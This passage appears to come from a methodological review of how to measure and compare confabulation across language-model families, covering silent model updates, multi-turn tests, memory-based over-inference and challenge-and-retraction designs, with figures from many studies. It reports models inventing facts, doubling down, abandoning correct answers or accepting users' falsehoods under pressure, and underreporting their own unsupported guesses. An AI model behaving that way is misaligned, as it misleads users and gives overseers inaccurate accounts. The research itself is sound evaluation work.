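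Even with three models from each family, the result can depend on which models are chosen. The nano, mini and standard sizes of GPT-5 average 77.6%, compared with 68.4% for the three Claude models. If the GPT models are instead GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 with reasoning and GPT-5.2 with reasoning, their average falls to 64.8%, below the Claude average. Both selections are defensible, because the first covers a single generation in three sizes and the second leaves out a very small model that may have no Claude counterpart.

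Within the GPT line, the confabulation rate was 13 points lower at the standard size than at nano, 11 to 13 points lower in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-5, and 5 to 7 points lower with reasoning on. The two makers' best models without search differed by 6 points.

*HalluWorld* (2026), which checks models' statements against simulated worlds, shows a similar pattern on its hardest items. GPT models ranged from 17% (GPT-5.5 with reasoning) to 40% (GPT-4o mini), while Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 stayed between 18% and 20%. These results don't establish that Claude is the more uniform family, because the two Claude models are of the same generation and the GPT models go back to 2024. Differences in size within a family don't always produce a spread. In Dasu and colleagues' coding test, gpt-oss 20B and 120B had the same overall rate.

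### Drift

Aledhari and colleagues' *Response drift across frontier large language models* uses "drift" to mean the distance between a chatbot's answer and a single reference answer that several experts had agreed on, so a correct answer that differs from the reference also counts as drift. The paper does not measure change over time, because volunteers collected the answers in a single round between December 2025 and February 2026. Eight of the ten chatbots scored between 78% and 81%, and Claude and Gemini scored well below that range.

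In Vasilyev (2026), *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, five chatbot configurations from Mistral, Google and Anthropic rated the same 40 actions by US presidents and 15 imaginary reforms twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. They rated the presidential actions on a scale from −5 to +5. Ratings from the same Claude or Gemini configuration 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average, while ratings from different models on the same day differed by 0.67 to 0.88. The Claude models were closer to one another than to the other makers' models, but even Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 differed from each other by more than either changed in a month.

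The exception was Mistral, whose chat service moved to a new system on 27 September. The main change Vasilyev saw on the screen was a renamed option. Mistral's average confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5, and its ratings became milder and moved closer to the other chatbots'. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 also behaved differently for several days each, with no announcement. These are opinions with no right answer, so the size of the changes doesn't directly measure confabulation. But the changes show that a service can change during a test without the tester being told.

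A fixed version name gives some protection against changes in the model, but perhaps not complete protection. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used one dated version of GPT-4o as an evaluator and found an effect that averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May but was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper attributes this to a silent update, though exact zeros could also come from a fault in the experiment. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) repeated its test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 after seven weeks, under the same name, and found that one bias had roughly halved and another had not changed.

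Other behaviour is steadier. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) tracked which brands a chatbot recommended over several weeks. When the chatbot had always named a brand or had never named it, that pattern held in 94.5% to 97.5% of cases and never reversed.

Announced updates can change a ranking more than any of this. In Roig's data at 32,000 tokens, DeepSeek V3 fabricated 26% of the time and GLM 4.5 only 1%. The order reversed in later versions, with DeepSeek V3.1 at 6% and GLM 4.7 at 16%. A reader who used the older models' ranking to choose between the newer ones would pick the one that fabricates more often with documents of that length.

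### The model and the product

A chat assistant is a model plus the system its maker builds around it, including the *system prompt* (standing instructions that the user doesn't see), web search, safety filters and *routing* (the choice of which model handles a request). In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) distinguish changes to the model from changes to this surrounding system, and from differences between a company's chat website and its API.

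The product, tools and software around a model can change its results a lot or hardly at all. In Aledhari and colleagues' study, ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot both ran on GPT-5.2 and scored 80.4% and 79.9%. But on HalluHard, web search reversed the order of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In Roig's study, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated 14% of the time on one group of servers and 6% on another, probably because the servers used different versions of the same program to run the model.

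A researcher who wants to know whether one company's training produces less confabulation should give every model the same system prompt, the same search tool or none, and a comparable allowance for reasoning, with no routing. But the results will describe models in a form that few people use.

A **buyer**, by contrast, should test each product as supplied and hold only its own questions and marking constant. A law firm choosing an assistant, for example, is paying partly for the product's search and routing. After the purchase, the firm wants the product to stay the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that companies rerun their own tests before adopting an update and block any update that fails. This works only if the provider lets them keep using the old version in the meantime.

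For a regulator, the system that someone evaluated has to match the one the public uses, including its filters, system prompt and routing. Abraham and Bucknall looked for evidence of this match at nine model providers. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list showing which version a general name such as "gpt-5" currently points to. None published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model it serves is the one in its safety evaluation. DeepSeek has kept the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times.

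A regulator may also need results at more than one reasoning setting, because customers can often turn reasoning down to save money. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it deliberately harmful, and then tested it for self-interested behaviour and compliance with harmful requests. With reasoning on, its answers barely changed until 90% of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. Kaplan did not test for invented facts, but the same comparison would be easy to add to a confabulation test.

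## What does a single-turn test miss when a conversation continues?

A single-turn test ends before a reader can ask model A a follow-up question, such as who published *The Ferryman's Arithmetic*. It misses later errors that build on the invented plot and any correction the model makes unprompted. It also misses effects on later conversations, since an assistant with memory might store that the reader likes this book and use that to recommend similar ones.

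A single-turn test measures the first error well. Every model receives the same words with nothing before them, so a difference between the replies must come from the models or from chance. In a conversation, each model's earlier replies become part of its input, so the researcher no longer controls all of that input.

### HalluHard's three turns

HalluHard, the test by Fan and colleagues that reversed the order of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5, has 950 opening questions. There are 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. One legal question is whether a court can hear testimony that a mechanic accused of assault had said, the night before, that he was going to visit his mother a thousand miles away. One coding task is to name five Scala libraries that keep a cluster of servers in sync. GPT-5-mini wrote the research questions from the abstracts of papers published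 up to 2023. Half of the papers had 5 to 30 citations and half had more than 1,000.

A second language model plays the user. It reads the conversation so far and writes a natural follow-up question, which the model under test answers with the whole conversation in its context. This happens twice, so each conversation contains three replies. Outside coding, every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

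To save money, Fan and colleagues used only 100 of the 250 opening questions in each of the three non-coding subjects. The judge checks up to five randomly chosen claims per reply, or at most 1,500 per model and subject, which Fan and colleagues consider enough for a reliable estimate. In coding, it grades 600 whole replies. The 1,500 claims come from only 100 conversations. If claims in the same conversation have a correlation of 0.2, they provide about as much information as 395 independent claims, and the margin of error on a rate near 50% is ±5 points instead of ±2.5.

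The models date from August to December 2025. Their overall rates, with and without web search, are averages over all three turns, so they don't show whether a model went wrong in the first turn or later.

### Why the rate changes from turn to turn

In law, research and medicine, the confabulation rate rises as the conversation goes on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models reading their own earlier mistakes and building on them. As evidence, they counted how many of the wrong references in a model's first replies to research questions reappeared in later replies. The idea dates back to at least 2023, when researchers used "snowballing" for the false explanations a model gives to support an earlier wrong answer.

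| Model | Wrong references | Reappeared later | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 152 | 19 | 13% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 223 | 21 | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 331 | 21 | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 433 | 16 | 4% |

The share is a poor basis for ranking these models, because the two with the highest shares made the fewest wrong references to begin with. A model may also repeat the same few sources throughout a conversation, whether they are right or wrong. To find out whether GPT-5.2 is more likely to repeat wrong references than correct ones, a researcher would also need to know how often its correct references reappear.

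Repeated references probably explain little of the rise. GPT-5.2 had 34 repeats, against up to 1,000 claims checked in its second and third replies. If each repeat supported one claim, that would be about 3% of the claims, and most of its claims on research questions failed anyway. This count doesn't capture other ways errors can spread, such as when a model reasons from a ruling it invented earlier.

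In coding, the rate falls from turn to turn. Fan and colleagues explain that these conversations begin with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function, which leaves less room for invention. This is plausible, but it weakens their explanation for the other subjects, where the questions may get harder as the conversation continues. In law, for example, the model playing the user has instructions to ask something specific about precedents, cases or principles. A model may state a general rule of evidence correctly because the rule appears in many textbooks, and still invent the leading case when asked for it next. The rate would then rise even if the model's earlier mistakes were not in its context.

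A researcher could separate the two explanations by rewriting the third question in each conversation to stand alone and asking it in a fresh session. The question would be responsible if the error rate stayed as high, and something in the conversation would be responsible if it fell.

A rise in fabrication can also come from the way errors are counted. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) reports a score for avoiding fabricated details in simulated conversations with four Qwen models, from 4B to 397B. The score fell in all four, and the largest drop, of 7 to 8 points, came between the first and second turns. But each score covers everything the model has said up to that point, so a fabrication in the first reply still lowers the score at the third. Suppose one reply in ten contains a new fabrication at every turn. The share of conversations without any fabrication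 then goes from 90% to 81% to 73% over three turns. It drops most at the start, as the Qwen scores did, although the model has not become less reliable. Reporting new errors, repeated errors and corrections separately for each turn avoids this problem.

### After the first reply, the questions differ

HalluHard gives every model the same opening questions, but the follow-ups depend on each model's answers, so two models can end up taking different tests. For example, the opening question might be about a novel that doesn't exist. If model A invents a plot with a drowned brother, the next question might be why the heroine forgives him, while if model B says it knows of no such novel, the next question might be about real novels set in river towns.

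Suppose model A invents a plot in 40% of its first replies and model B in 20%. After an invented plot, the follow-up question assumes the plot is real, and both models confabulate 60% of the time. After any other first reply, both confabulate 20% of the time. On the second turn, A confabulates in 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 20% = 36% of conversations, and B in 28%. A second-turn ranking would put B ahead by 8 points, even though both models would do equally well on the same second question.

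A crossed design has less of an advantage after the first turn because the difficulty of a follow-up that only one model receives does not cancel out when the models are compared.

Models also differ in how many claims they make. HalluHard limits the effect on the rate by checking at most a fixed number of claims per reply, but a user reads the whole reply. On legal cases, the share of Opus 4.5's claims that failed was 46.2% at low reasoning effort and 44.8% at high effort. The number of failed claims still rose from about 547 to about 651, because the model made 1,454 claims in the sample at high effort, compared with 1,184 at low effort. The model then reads those failed claims as part of the conversation before its next reply.

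Chance variation in the follow-ups seems to matter less. Fan and colleagues ran GLM-4.7 at three temperatures, presumably with new follow-ups each time, and its average rate was 77.1%, 77.2% and 77.5%. The rate for legal cases varied more, from 64.6% to 69.4%. But these runs of a single model can't show whether the follow-ups are systematically harder for one model than for another.

### Fixed scripts, shared histories and adaptive users

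The simplest way to make later turns comparable is to write the user's messages in advance, so that every model gets the same words. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) does something similar in one experiment by taking the later messages from real conversations in the WildChat collection, though it checks chatbots' replies against design requirements and does not look for false claims. But messages chosen in advance may not fit the replies. "How does it end?" follows naturally from a plot summary, but it sounds odd, or even like pressure to guess, after model B has replied that it doesn't know the book. A fixed script also makes only the user's half of the conversation the same, since each model still gets its own earlier answers as input.

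With a **shared opening history**, the researcher writes or records the first exchange, gives the same text to every model as if the reply in it were the model's own, and compares what the models say next. This is the best way to test whether a model builds on a false statement already in the conversation. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) uses a related method within one conversation, altering the model's earlier replies while keeping the user's messages unchanged. Its results show how a model's history affects its later behaviour, but only for those user messages. As the paper notes, a real user might have responded differently to the altered replies.

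The choice of conversation history can favour one model. A history in which the assistant invents a plot is typical of model A but not of model B, so B may be quicker to correct the invention because it would never have made it. The researcher can allow for this by recording first exchanges from both models and having each model continue both sets. In the made-up example, this would give the following second-turn error rates.

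| | Continuing A's conversations | Continuing B's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 36% | 28% |
| Model B | 36% | 28% |

An ordinary multi-turn test measures A only on A's conversations and B only on B's. The full table shows that the 8-point gap comes entirely from the first replies.

Finally, the researcher can keep *adaptive follow-ups*, which respond to what the model has said, and adjust for their differences afterwards. Someone who doesn't know which model received each question classifies the questions, for instance by how specific they are and whether they assume something false. The researcher then adds this classification to the statistical model. This keeps the conversation natural, but it works only if both models receive enough questions of each kind and the classification captures what makes a question hard. If B almost never invents a plot, there will be too few questions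 about B's invented plots to compare with those about A's.

Adjustment can also remove an effect the researcher wants to measure. A's users would get a false second answer 36% of the time, because A's first errors lead to harder questions. A company choosing between two assistants should therefore use the unadjusted rates from adaptive conversations. A researcher who wants to know which model handles an earlier error better should use shared histories. Fixed scripts suit comparisons of many models, provided the messages make sense after either an answer or an abstention.

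### What follows a wrong first answer

A model that gives a wrong answer may correct itself without being asked, and then go back to the wrong answer. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, studied 20-turn conversations that began with either a right or a wrong answer. They used two Llama and two Qwen models, all open-weight, and took the follow-up questions from a prepared library.

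They did not count changes of mind. After each reply, a small program called a detector used the model's internal activity to estimate how likely the reply was to be false, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their measure, SpikeScore, is the sharpest bend in that series of estimates. For three consecutive estimates *a*, *b* and *c*, the bend is

|*a* − 2*b* + *c*|,

and SpikeScore is the largest value in the conversation. Estimates of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 give 1.3, while 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 give only 0.2.

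For Llama 3.1 8B, the average SpikeScore was more than twice as high in conversations that began with a wrong answer. This held whichever of six datasets the detector was trained on, with testing on conversations from the other five. In one example from Deng and colleagues, the model repeatedly switches between contradictory answers after starting with a wrong one, whereas a conversation that starts correctly has only minor corrections. The example suggests that swings in the detector's estimates reflect real reversals in the model's answers, but the averages don't prove it.

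These results also don't prove that the first error caused the swings. Models tend to get a question wrong when they are unsure of the answer, and the same uncertainty could make them waver for the next 19 turns. A researcher could test this by putting a wrong answer into the conversation history for a question the model normally gets right. If the model still wavered, the error would be at least partly responsible.

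Because models can reverse their answers, a comparison of families needs to check more than one later turn. A model that is wrong on the first turn, right on the fifth and wrong again on the tenth could seem to have corrected itself if the test stopped at the fifth turn, or never to have changed if only the first and tenth were checked. The follow-up questions here were also neutral. If a user disputes an answer instead, the model may change it more because of the user than because of the facts.

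### Guesses that stay in memory

Some assistants keep information about their users between sessions, so a false statement can outlast the conversation in which it first appeared. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, August 2026) examines what models infer about people. Suppose a user mentions being a software engineer, having gone rock climbing, and owning a cat that knocked over some coffee. A model might conclude that the user is single, likes indie rock and lives in a minimalist flat.

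Sun and colleagues gave 12 models from seven families three facts about each of 150 invented people and set tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's home. A judge then classified 143,616 claims about these people. A claim counted as *over-inference* if it rested on a stereotype or had no basis in the three facts. An unsupported guess counted even if it matched the person's hidden profile, so over-inference is not quite confabulation as defined here. It is closer to Bortolotti's view of human confabulation, which focuses on the lack of grounds.

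In this single-turn part, the models were fairly close together, with over-inference ranging from 35.1% of claims for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3 8B. Rates varied more by task, from 27% to 59%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the second-lowest rate, 35.4%, but the judge was Claude Opus 4.7, so a judge from another family would make that result more convincing.

Sun and colleagues then ran a pilot in which the models updated a stored profile of the user over eight rounds. For 9 of the 12 models, the number of inferred attributes grew roughly linearly, by about 5 to 15 per round, which would add up to 40 to 120 after eight rounds. The five models that accumulated attributes fastest removed only 0.4% to 5% of earlier ones. Two others removed 70% to 82%, largely replacing their profiles instead of adding to them.

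These differences are much larger than those in the single-turn test, where the models' over-inference rates were within 14 points of one another. With memory switched on, one model could keep almost every guess while another could discard most of them, so a buyer who looked only at the single-turn rates might underestimate how much the choice of model matters. Discarding more is not always better, since a model that rewrites its notes every time may also lose things the user actually said.

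The pilot used only two invented people, too few to rank model families. Its instructions also told the models to preserve earlier attributes, so some of the persistence may come from following those instructions. The count of inferred attributes can include reasonable guesses, so not every inferred attribute is unsupported. A comparison of families would need many more invented people, and tests both with and without the instruction to preserve earlier attributes.

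The pilot also can't show whether guesses lead to more guesses. If they did, each round should add more than the last. Sun and colleagues call the growth linear because a straight line explained more than 90% of the variation in the nine models, but that fit doesn't rule out accelerating growth. Over eight rounds, a straight line would explain 95% of the variation even if the total grew with the square of the number of rounds.

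When asked to check their own notes, the models were poor judges of how much they had made up. Qwen3 8B labelled 13% of its own claims as over-inference, while the judge labelled 49% that way. Across the 12 models, those that reported the least over-inference tended to have the most, although with so few models the correlation could be due to chance. Self-checks were better at picking out the weaker claims of a single model, so they may help remove weak claims from a profile, but they can't be used to compare models.

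### Does the first turn predict the later ones?

A ranking of models from a single-turn test probably holds to some extent when the conversation continues. In the four Qwen models that simulated users talked to, the score for avoiding fabrication fell by 7.1 to 8.3 points from the first turn to the second, so only models less than 1.2 points apart on the first turn could have changed places. However, the models all belong to one family, and the second-turn scores include the first reply, which helps to preserve the order.

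EUDAIMONIA reports an experiment with a simulated user in which models that broke a requirement in their first reply were more likely to commit further violations later. But even when the first reply was clean, the model broke the requirement within the next three exchanges in 45.9% of conversations. In these conversations, the violation rate per turn rose from 25.6% on the second turn to 31.5% on the fourth. If violations were independent across turns, those rates would produce at least one violation in about 64% of the conversations. The observed 45.9% is lower because violations cluster in certain conversations, so a test needs many separate conversations, and lengthening a few is a poor substitute. If false claims follow the same pattern, a single-turn test could rank models correctly and still greatly understate how often users encounter an error.

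Models can also differ in ways that appear only later in a conversation. *FailureScope* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 363 multi-turn tasks, such as keeping track of accumulating instructions or recovering from an error. The tasks fell into six groups according to which models failed on them. In three of the groups, the models differed in a way that the shortest conversations did not reveal. Because these tasks measure skill, they show that the first turn can miss differences between models, but not that it misses differences in confabulation.

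Haiku and GPT-5 swap ranks between a single-turn test and HalluHard, but the added turns may not be the cause, because the tests also differ in their questions, scoring and answer length. A researcher can avoid those differences by ranking the models within HalluHard, once on their first replies, when they all faced the same questions, and again on their third. If the order changes, having the models continue one another's conversations would show whether they handle errors differently or only received different follow-up questions.

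## How can retraction and doubling down under challenge be compared?

A *challenge* is a follow-up message that questions or disputes an answer, such as "Are you sure?" If a user challenges model A's plot for *The Ferryman's Arithmetic*, the model might reply that it knows of no such novel, which is a *retraction*. Or it might repeat the claim about the widowed heroine and add a publisher, which is *doubling down*. Counting retractions isn't enough to compare models, because a model that withdraws whatever a user disputes would get an excellent score. The researcher therefore has to challenge right answers too. Abandoning a right answer after a challenge is a *flip*.

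### The outcome table

| First answer | Kept | Replaced | Withdrawn, with nothing in its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer stands | Flip to a false answer | Flip to "I don't know" |
| Wrong | Doubling down | Retraction, followed by the right answer or a new false one | Retraction alone |

When asked about an invented novel, a model should first abstain. If model B first replies that it knows of no such book and then supplies a plot because the reader insists, it has flipped. When a model replaces one wrong answer with another, such as changing the drowned brother to a drowned sister, the withdrawal and the new falsehood need to be counted separately. Multiple-choice tests usually have no last column, because the model has to pick a letter.

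Some replies are hard to place in the table. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that when models correct a user's false claims, they mix agreement with disagreement in ways that can hide the correction. An apology also doesn't reliably show whether a model changed its answer. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged OLMo-2 7B, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions. On 80% of the questions it had answered correctly, the model opened with a concession such as "You're right" but kept its answer. It abandoned its answer on only 20%. A judge that read just the opening words would have recorded a flip almost every time. The judge should compare the claim in the first reply with the final claim in the second.

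### Why retraction alone rewards a model that yields to everyone

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, with 60 right and 40 wrong, and the researcher challenges every answer.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers withdrawn | 36 of 40 (90%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Right answers withdrawn | 36 of 60 (60%) | 3 of 60 (5%) |
| Right answers still standing | 24 | 57 |
| Wrong answers still standing | 4 | 20 |
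| Discrimination | 0.30 | 0.45 |

A has a far higher retraction rate than B, but it also withdraws most of its right answers, and a model that withdrew every answer would score even higher, at 100%. *Discrimination* corrects for this. It is the withdrawal rate for wrong answers minus the withdrawal rate for right ones, so it is zero for a model that withdraws everything, for one that withdraws nothing, and on average for one that decides at random. B has higher discrimination, and its withdrawals are also more informative. Twenty of its 23 withdrawn answers were wrong, compared with 36 of A's 72, so a user who sees A back down learns almost nothing about whether the answer was false.

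The choice between models depends on how much a wrong answer matters as well as on discrimination. After the challenge, A keeps 24 right answers and 4 wrong ones (14% wrong), while B keeps 57 right and 20 wrong (26% wrong). If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *k* points, A scores 24 − 4*k* and B scores 57 − 20*k*, so A is the better choice once *k* exceeds about 2. Readers can make this calculation only if the researcher publishes both withdrawal rates and the number of answers used to calculate each.

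They also need a margin of error, which is wide for a difference between two differences. In this example, it is about ±0.23 on a gap of 0.15, assuming all replies are independent. The researcher would need about 460 questions per model, rather than 100, for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size.

### Four kinds of challenge

| Challenge | Example | What a good model does |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | "Are you sure?" | Keeps right answers and withdraws wrong ones |
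| Bare denial | "You are wrong!" | The same, since the user has given no reason |
| Correct evidence | A catalogue search that finds no such novel | Withdraws the wrong answer |
| Argument for a falsehood | A fluent case for a false answer | Keeps the right answer |

In many real challenges, the user names another answer without supporting it, which is more than a bare denial but less than an argument. The templates in *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) include a plain "That answer is incorrect" and appeals to the user's memory of learning a different answer, a colleague's memory of it, and an unnamed "official source". Mixing these wordings varies the authority of the source as well as the content of the challenge. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, models disputed a false statement less often when the prompt attributed it to a textbook rather than a friend.

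Laban and colleagues made the neutral question a standard test in 2023 with their FlipFlop experiment. They challenged models' answers on classification tasks with follow-ups such as "Are you sure?" and found that models often changed their answers and tended to become less accurate. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, extended the idea by separating harmful changes from useful ones and comparing a neutral question with a bare denial. They gave four models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions and marked the answers by hand without knowing which model had written them.

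| Model | "Are you sure?": right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | "You are wrong!": right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 169 (1%) | 7 of 31 (23%) | 14 of 169 (8%) | 11 of 31 (35%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 131 (7%) | 10 of 69 (14%) | 93 of 131 (71%) | 11 of 69 (16%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 72 of 133 (54%) | 6 of 67 (9%) | 30 of 133 (23%) | 11 of 67 (16%) |
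| Llama 4 Scout | 6 of 73 (8%) | 12 of 127 (9%) | 14 of 73 (19%) | 18 of 127 (14%) |

Claude was much steadier than GPT-5.2 under the neutral question and much less steady under the denial. These gaps are far too large to be chance, so two researchers who each used a different one of these challenges would have reached firm but opposite conclusions about which model gives way more. However, each challenge had only one wording, so the result may not hold for other expressions of doubt or denial.

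The columns count different things, so subtracting one from the other doesn't measure discrimination. A right answer counts as lost if the second answer is incorrect for any reason. A wrong answer counts as corrected only if the second answer is right, so a model that replaces a bad proof with a statement that it can't solve the problem gets no credit. A model that withdrew every answer without replacing any would lose 100% of its right answers and correct 0% of its wrong ones, for a difference of −1, although its discrimination is zero. The figures therefore show how often models lose right answers when challenged, but understate how often they abandon wrong ones.

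Saadat and Nemzer combine the results in a robustness score, scaled from 0 to 100. Each question earns two points if the answers before and after the challenge are both right, one if only one is, and none if neither is. The score is therefore the average of the accuracy before and after the challenge. A model that gets half the questions right at first scores 50 if it never changes an answer, but it also scores 50 if it turns every right answer wrong and every wrong answer right. Llama 4 Scout scores lowest under both challenges mainly because it began with 73 right answers, not because it yielded more than the others.

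### What a challenge does to accuracy

A simpler summary is the change in accuracy after a challenge. Lee writes it as

change = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*,

where *a* is the accuracy of the first answers, *c* the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and *k* the share of right answers that it abandons. The challenge helps only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). Take two models that both correct 40% of their wrong answers and abandon 10% of their right ones, for a break-even point of 80%. If one starts at 70% accuracy, it gains 5 points, and if the other starts at 90%, it loses 5. They react to challenges in exactly the same way, but a table of accuracy changes would present one as open to correction and the other as easily swayed.

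Lee's experiments also show that a model's response to a challenge depends heavily on how many tokens it has to reply. The challenge was "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", which combines a denial with a question. With at most 96 tokens to respond, Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers on a general knowledge test and abandoned 8% of its right ones. With a limit of 1,024 tokens on the same questions, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%. After the challenge, its accuracy fell slightly with the shorter limit, though that could be chance, and rose by 5.7 percentage points with the longer one.

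This matters for comparisons between families because models differ in how much they write. A limit of 256 tokens cut off 83% of Qwen3-4B's replies but only 31% of OLMo-2 7B's, so identical settings would have handicapped Qwen far more. The researcher should set a limit that almost no reply reaches and report how many did. Some corrections are also luck, since with four options, a model that changes a wrong answer at random will pick the right one a third of the time. Lee tested only small models, up to 8 billion parameters, with one wording, so these effects may differ in size in the large commercial assistants.

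### Arguments for a false answer

A bare denial tests whether a model gives way to disagreement. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) removed the social pressure and kept only the argument, to test whether a model gives way to bad reasoning. They first told a model to argue for a wrong option on a multiple-choice question, in one, three, five or ten sentences. In a fresh session, a model answered the same question. If it was right, it received the argument with a neutral introduction and answered again. They tested seven models on 2,052 questions in 57 subjects, with reasoning switched off.

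When each model was challenged with arguments it had written itself, flip rates ranged from 17.5% for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. These rates are averaged over four argument lengths, and length mattered much less than which model was tested. This comparison is not quite fair, because a model that writes better arguments gets a harder test. Nikeghbal and colleagues therefore also exchanged the ten-sentence arguments between models. Finally, for each question, they picked the argument that had flipped the most models.

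| Flip rate (%) | Own arguments | Other models' arguments | Most effective arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.8 | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.3 | 83.3 | 94.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 71.9 | 61.7 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.8 | 48.8 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.3 | 15.5 | 23.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 20.7 | 18.1 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 15.7 | 13.6 | 28.1 |

The large gaps between models remain whichever arguments are used. The order of the three steadiest models does depend on the arguments, and GPT-5.1 moves from third to first when all three models face the most effective arguments. GPT-5.1 also wrote about a quarter of those arguments, more than any other model. Llama 3.3 70B flipped far more often than the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, so size alone doesn't explain differences in steadiness across families.

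In the exchange of arguments, the challenged model explained 76.7% of the variance in flip rates, the model that wrote the argument 12.0%, and the subject 9.3%. These shares are not directly comparable with results from single-turn tests such as Dasu and colleagues' coding requests, where items mattered more than models, because Nikeghbal and colleagues analysed average rates for each combination of models and subject, which smooths out most of the variation between individual questions. The challenged model's share also depends on which models were tested, and one of them almost always gives way. The results support only the conclusion that, for these seven models, flip rates depend more on which model receives an argument than on which model wrote it.

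The subject still affects individual rates a great deal. Averaged over the models, the flip rate ranged from 21% in elementary mathematics to 81% in moral disputes. The answer key for moral disputes is itself debatable, so a changed answer there is less clearly a failure.

Nikeghbal and colleagues challenged only correct answers, which they acknowledge as a limitation. A model that never changed its answers would get a perfect flip rate of 0% on this test. Qwen3.5-35B may be good at recognising bad arguments, or it may keep its answers whatever the argument. Only a test that challenged its wrong answers could distinguish these explanations.

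### When the user brings the falsehood

Users also press false claims that the model never made. *What About the Scene With the Hitler Reference?* (Dutta, Datta and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called HAUNT. Five models wrote two true and two false statements about each of 1,000 films and 1,000 novels. Each model then checked the statements without seeing which it had labelled false. Finally, a user told the model that the two false statements it had written described favourite scenes.

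All five models checked the film statements with 91% to 95% accuracy, but they differed widely in how often they accepted false scenes in conversation. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepted 65% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 59%, while GPT-5 accepted 13%, Grok 4 11% and Claude Opus 4 very few. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The test has no answer key, so when a model accepts a statement that it had called false, it may have given in, or the statement may have been true. Each model is also tested on falsehoods it wrote itself, so one that writes subtler falsehoods faces a harder test.

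An earlier experiment in the same paper comes closer to challenging the model's answer. The user asked about "the scene with the Hitler reference" in each film, then insisted in a second message that the film had such a scene. The last column below is calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Confirmed a scene at first | Confirmed by the second message | Share of initial holdouts that gave in |
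|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 7.8% | 9.2% | 2% |
| Grok 4 | 34.1% | 39.3% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 55.7% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 46.1% | 67.9% | 40% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 58.5% | 77.3% | 45% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did about equally badly at first, but GPT-5's answers changed much more when the user persisted, a difference that a single-turn test would have missed. The experiment also shows the danger of challenging models mostly with falsehoods, because a model that denied every scene would have ranked first. Dutta and colleagues estimate that about 12% of the films do mention Hitler, so even if all of Claude's confirmations were correct, it failed to confirm some real references.

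Rates also varied widely within OpenAI's model family. By the second message, GPT-4o had confirmed a scene in 55% of the films and GPT-4.1 in 74%, so the result for GPT-5 doesn't represent the family as a whole.

A University of Arizona study in *Scientific Reports* used long conversations and still older models. In *Study*, the university's news release, Kelley lists the seven models as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a user kept repeating false statements, GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven did worse on obscure topics.

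Gemini, DeepSeek and both versions of GPT-4o corrected all their errors when given a second chance. DeepSeek was also the most persuadable of the seven models, so its perfect correction rate may partly reflect a tendency to withdraw nearly everything, like model A in the worked example. This is uncertain, because Kelley attributes DeepSeek's persuadability mostly to sarcastic replies that the researchers could not reliably interpret. Some models accepted a false statement, rejected it and then accepted it again within one conversation, so the result of challenging them once depends on when the challenge comes.

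### When the user is right

Far fewer of these studies challenge models with correct evidence, although that is the test a stubborn model should fail. A fair test needs matched pairs of arguments. For each question, the researcher writes one argument for the truth and one for a falsehood, equal in length, style and claimed source. Models that answered wrongly receive the true argument, and models that answered correctly receive the false one. The acceptance rate for true arguments minus the rate for false ones then measures discrimination. The difference is zero for a model that accepts every argument and for one that rejects them all.

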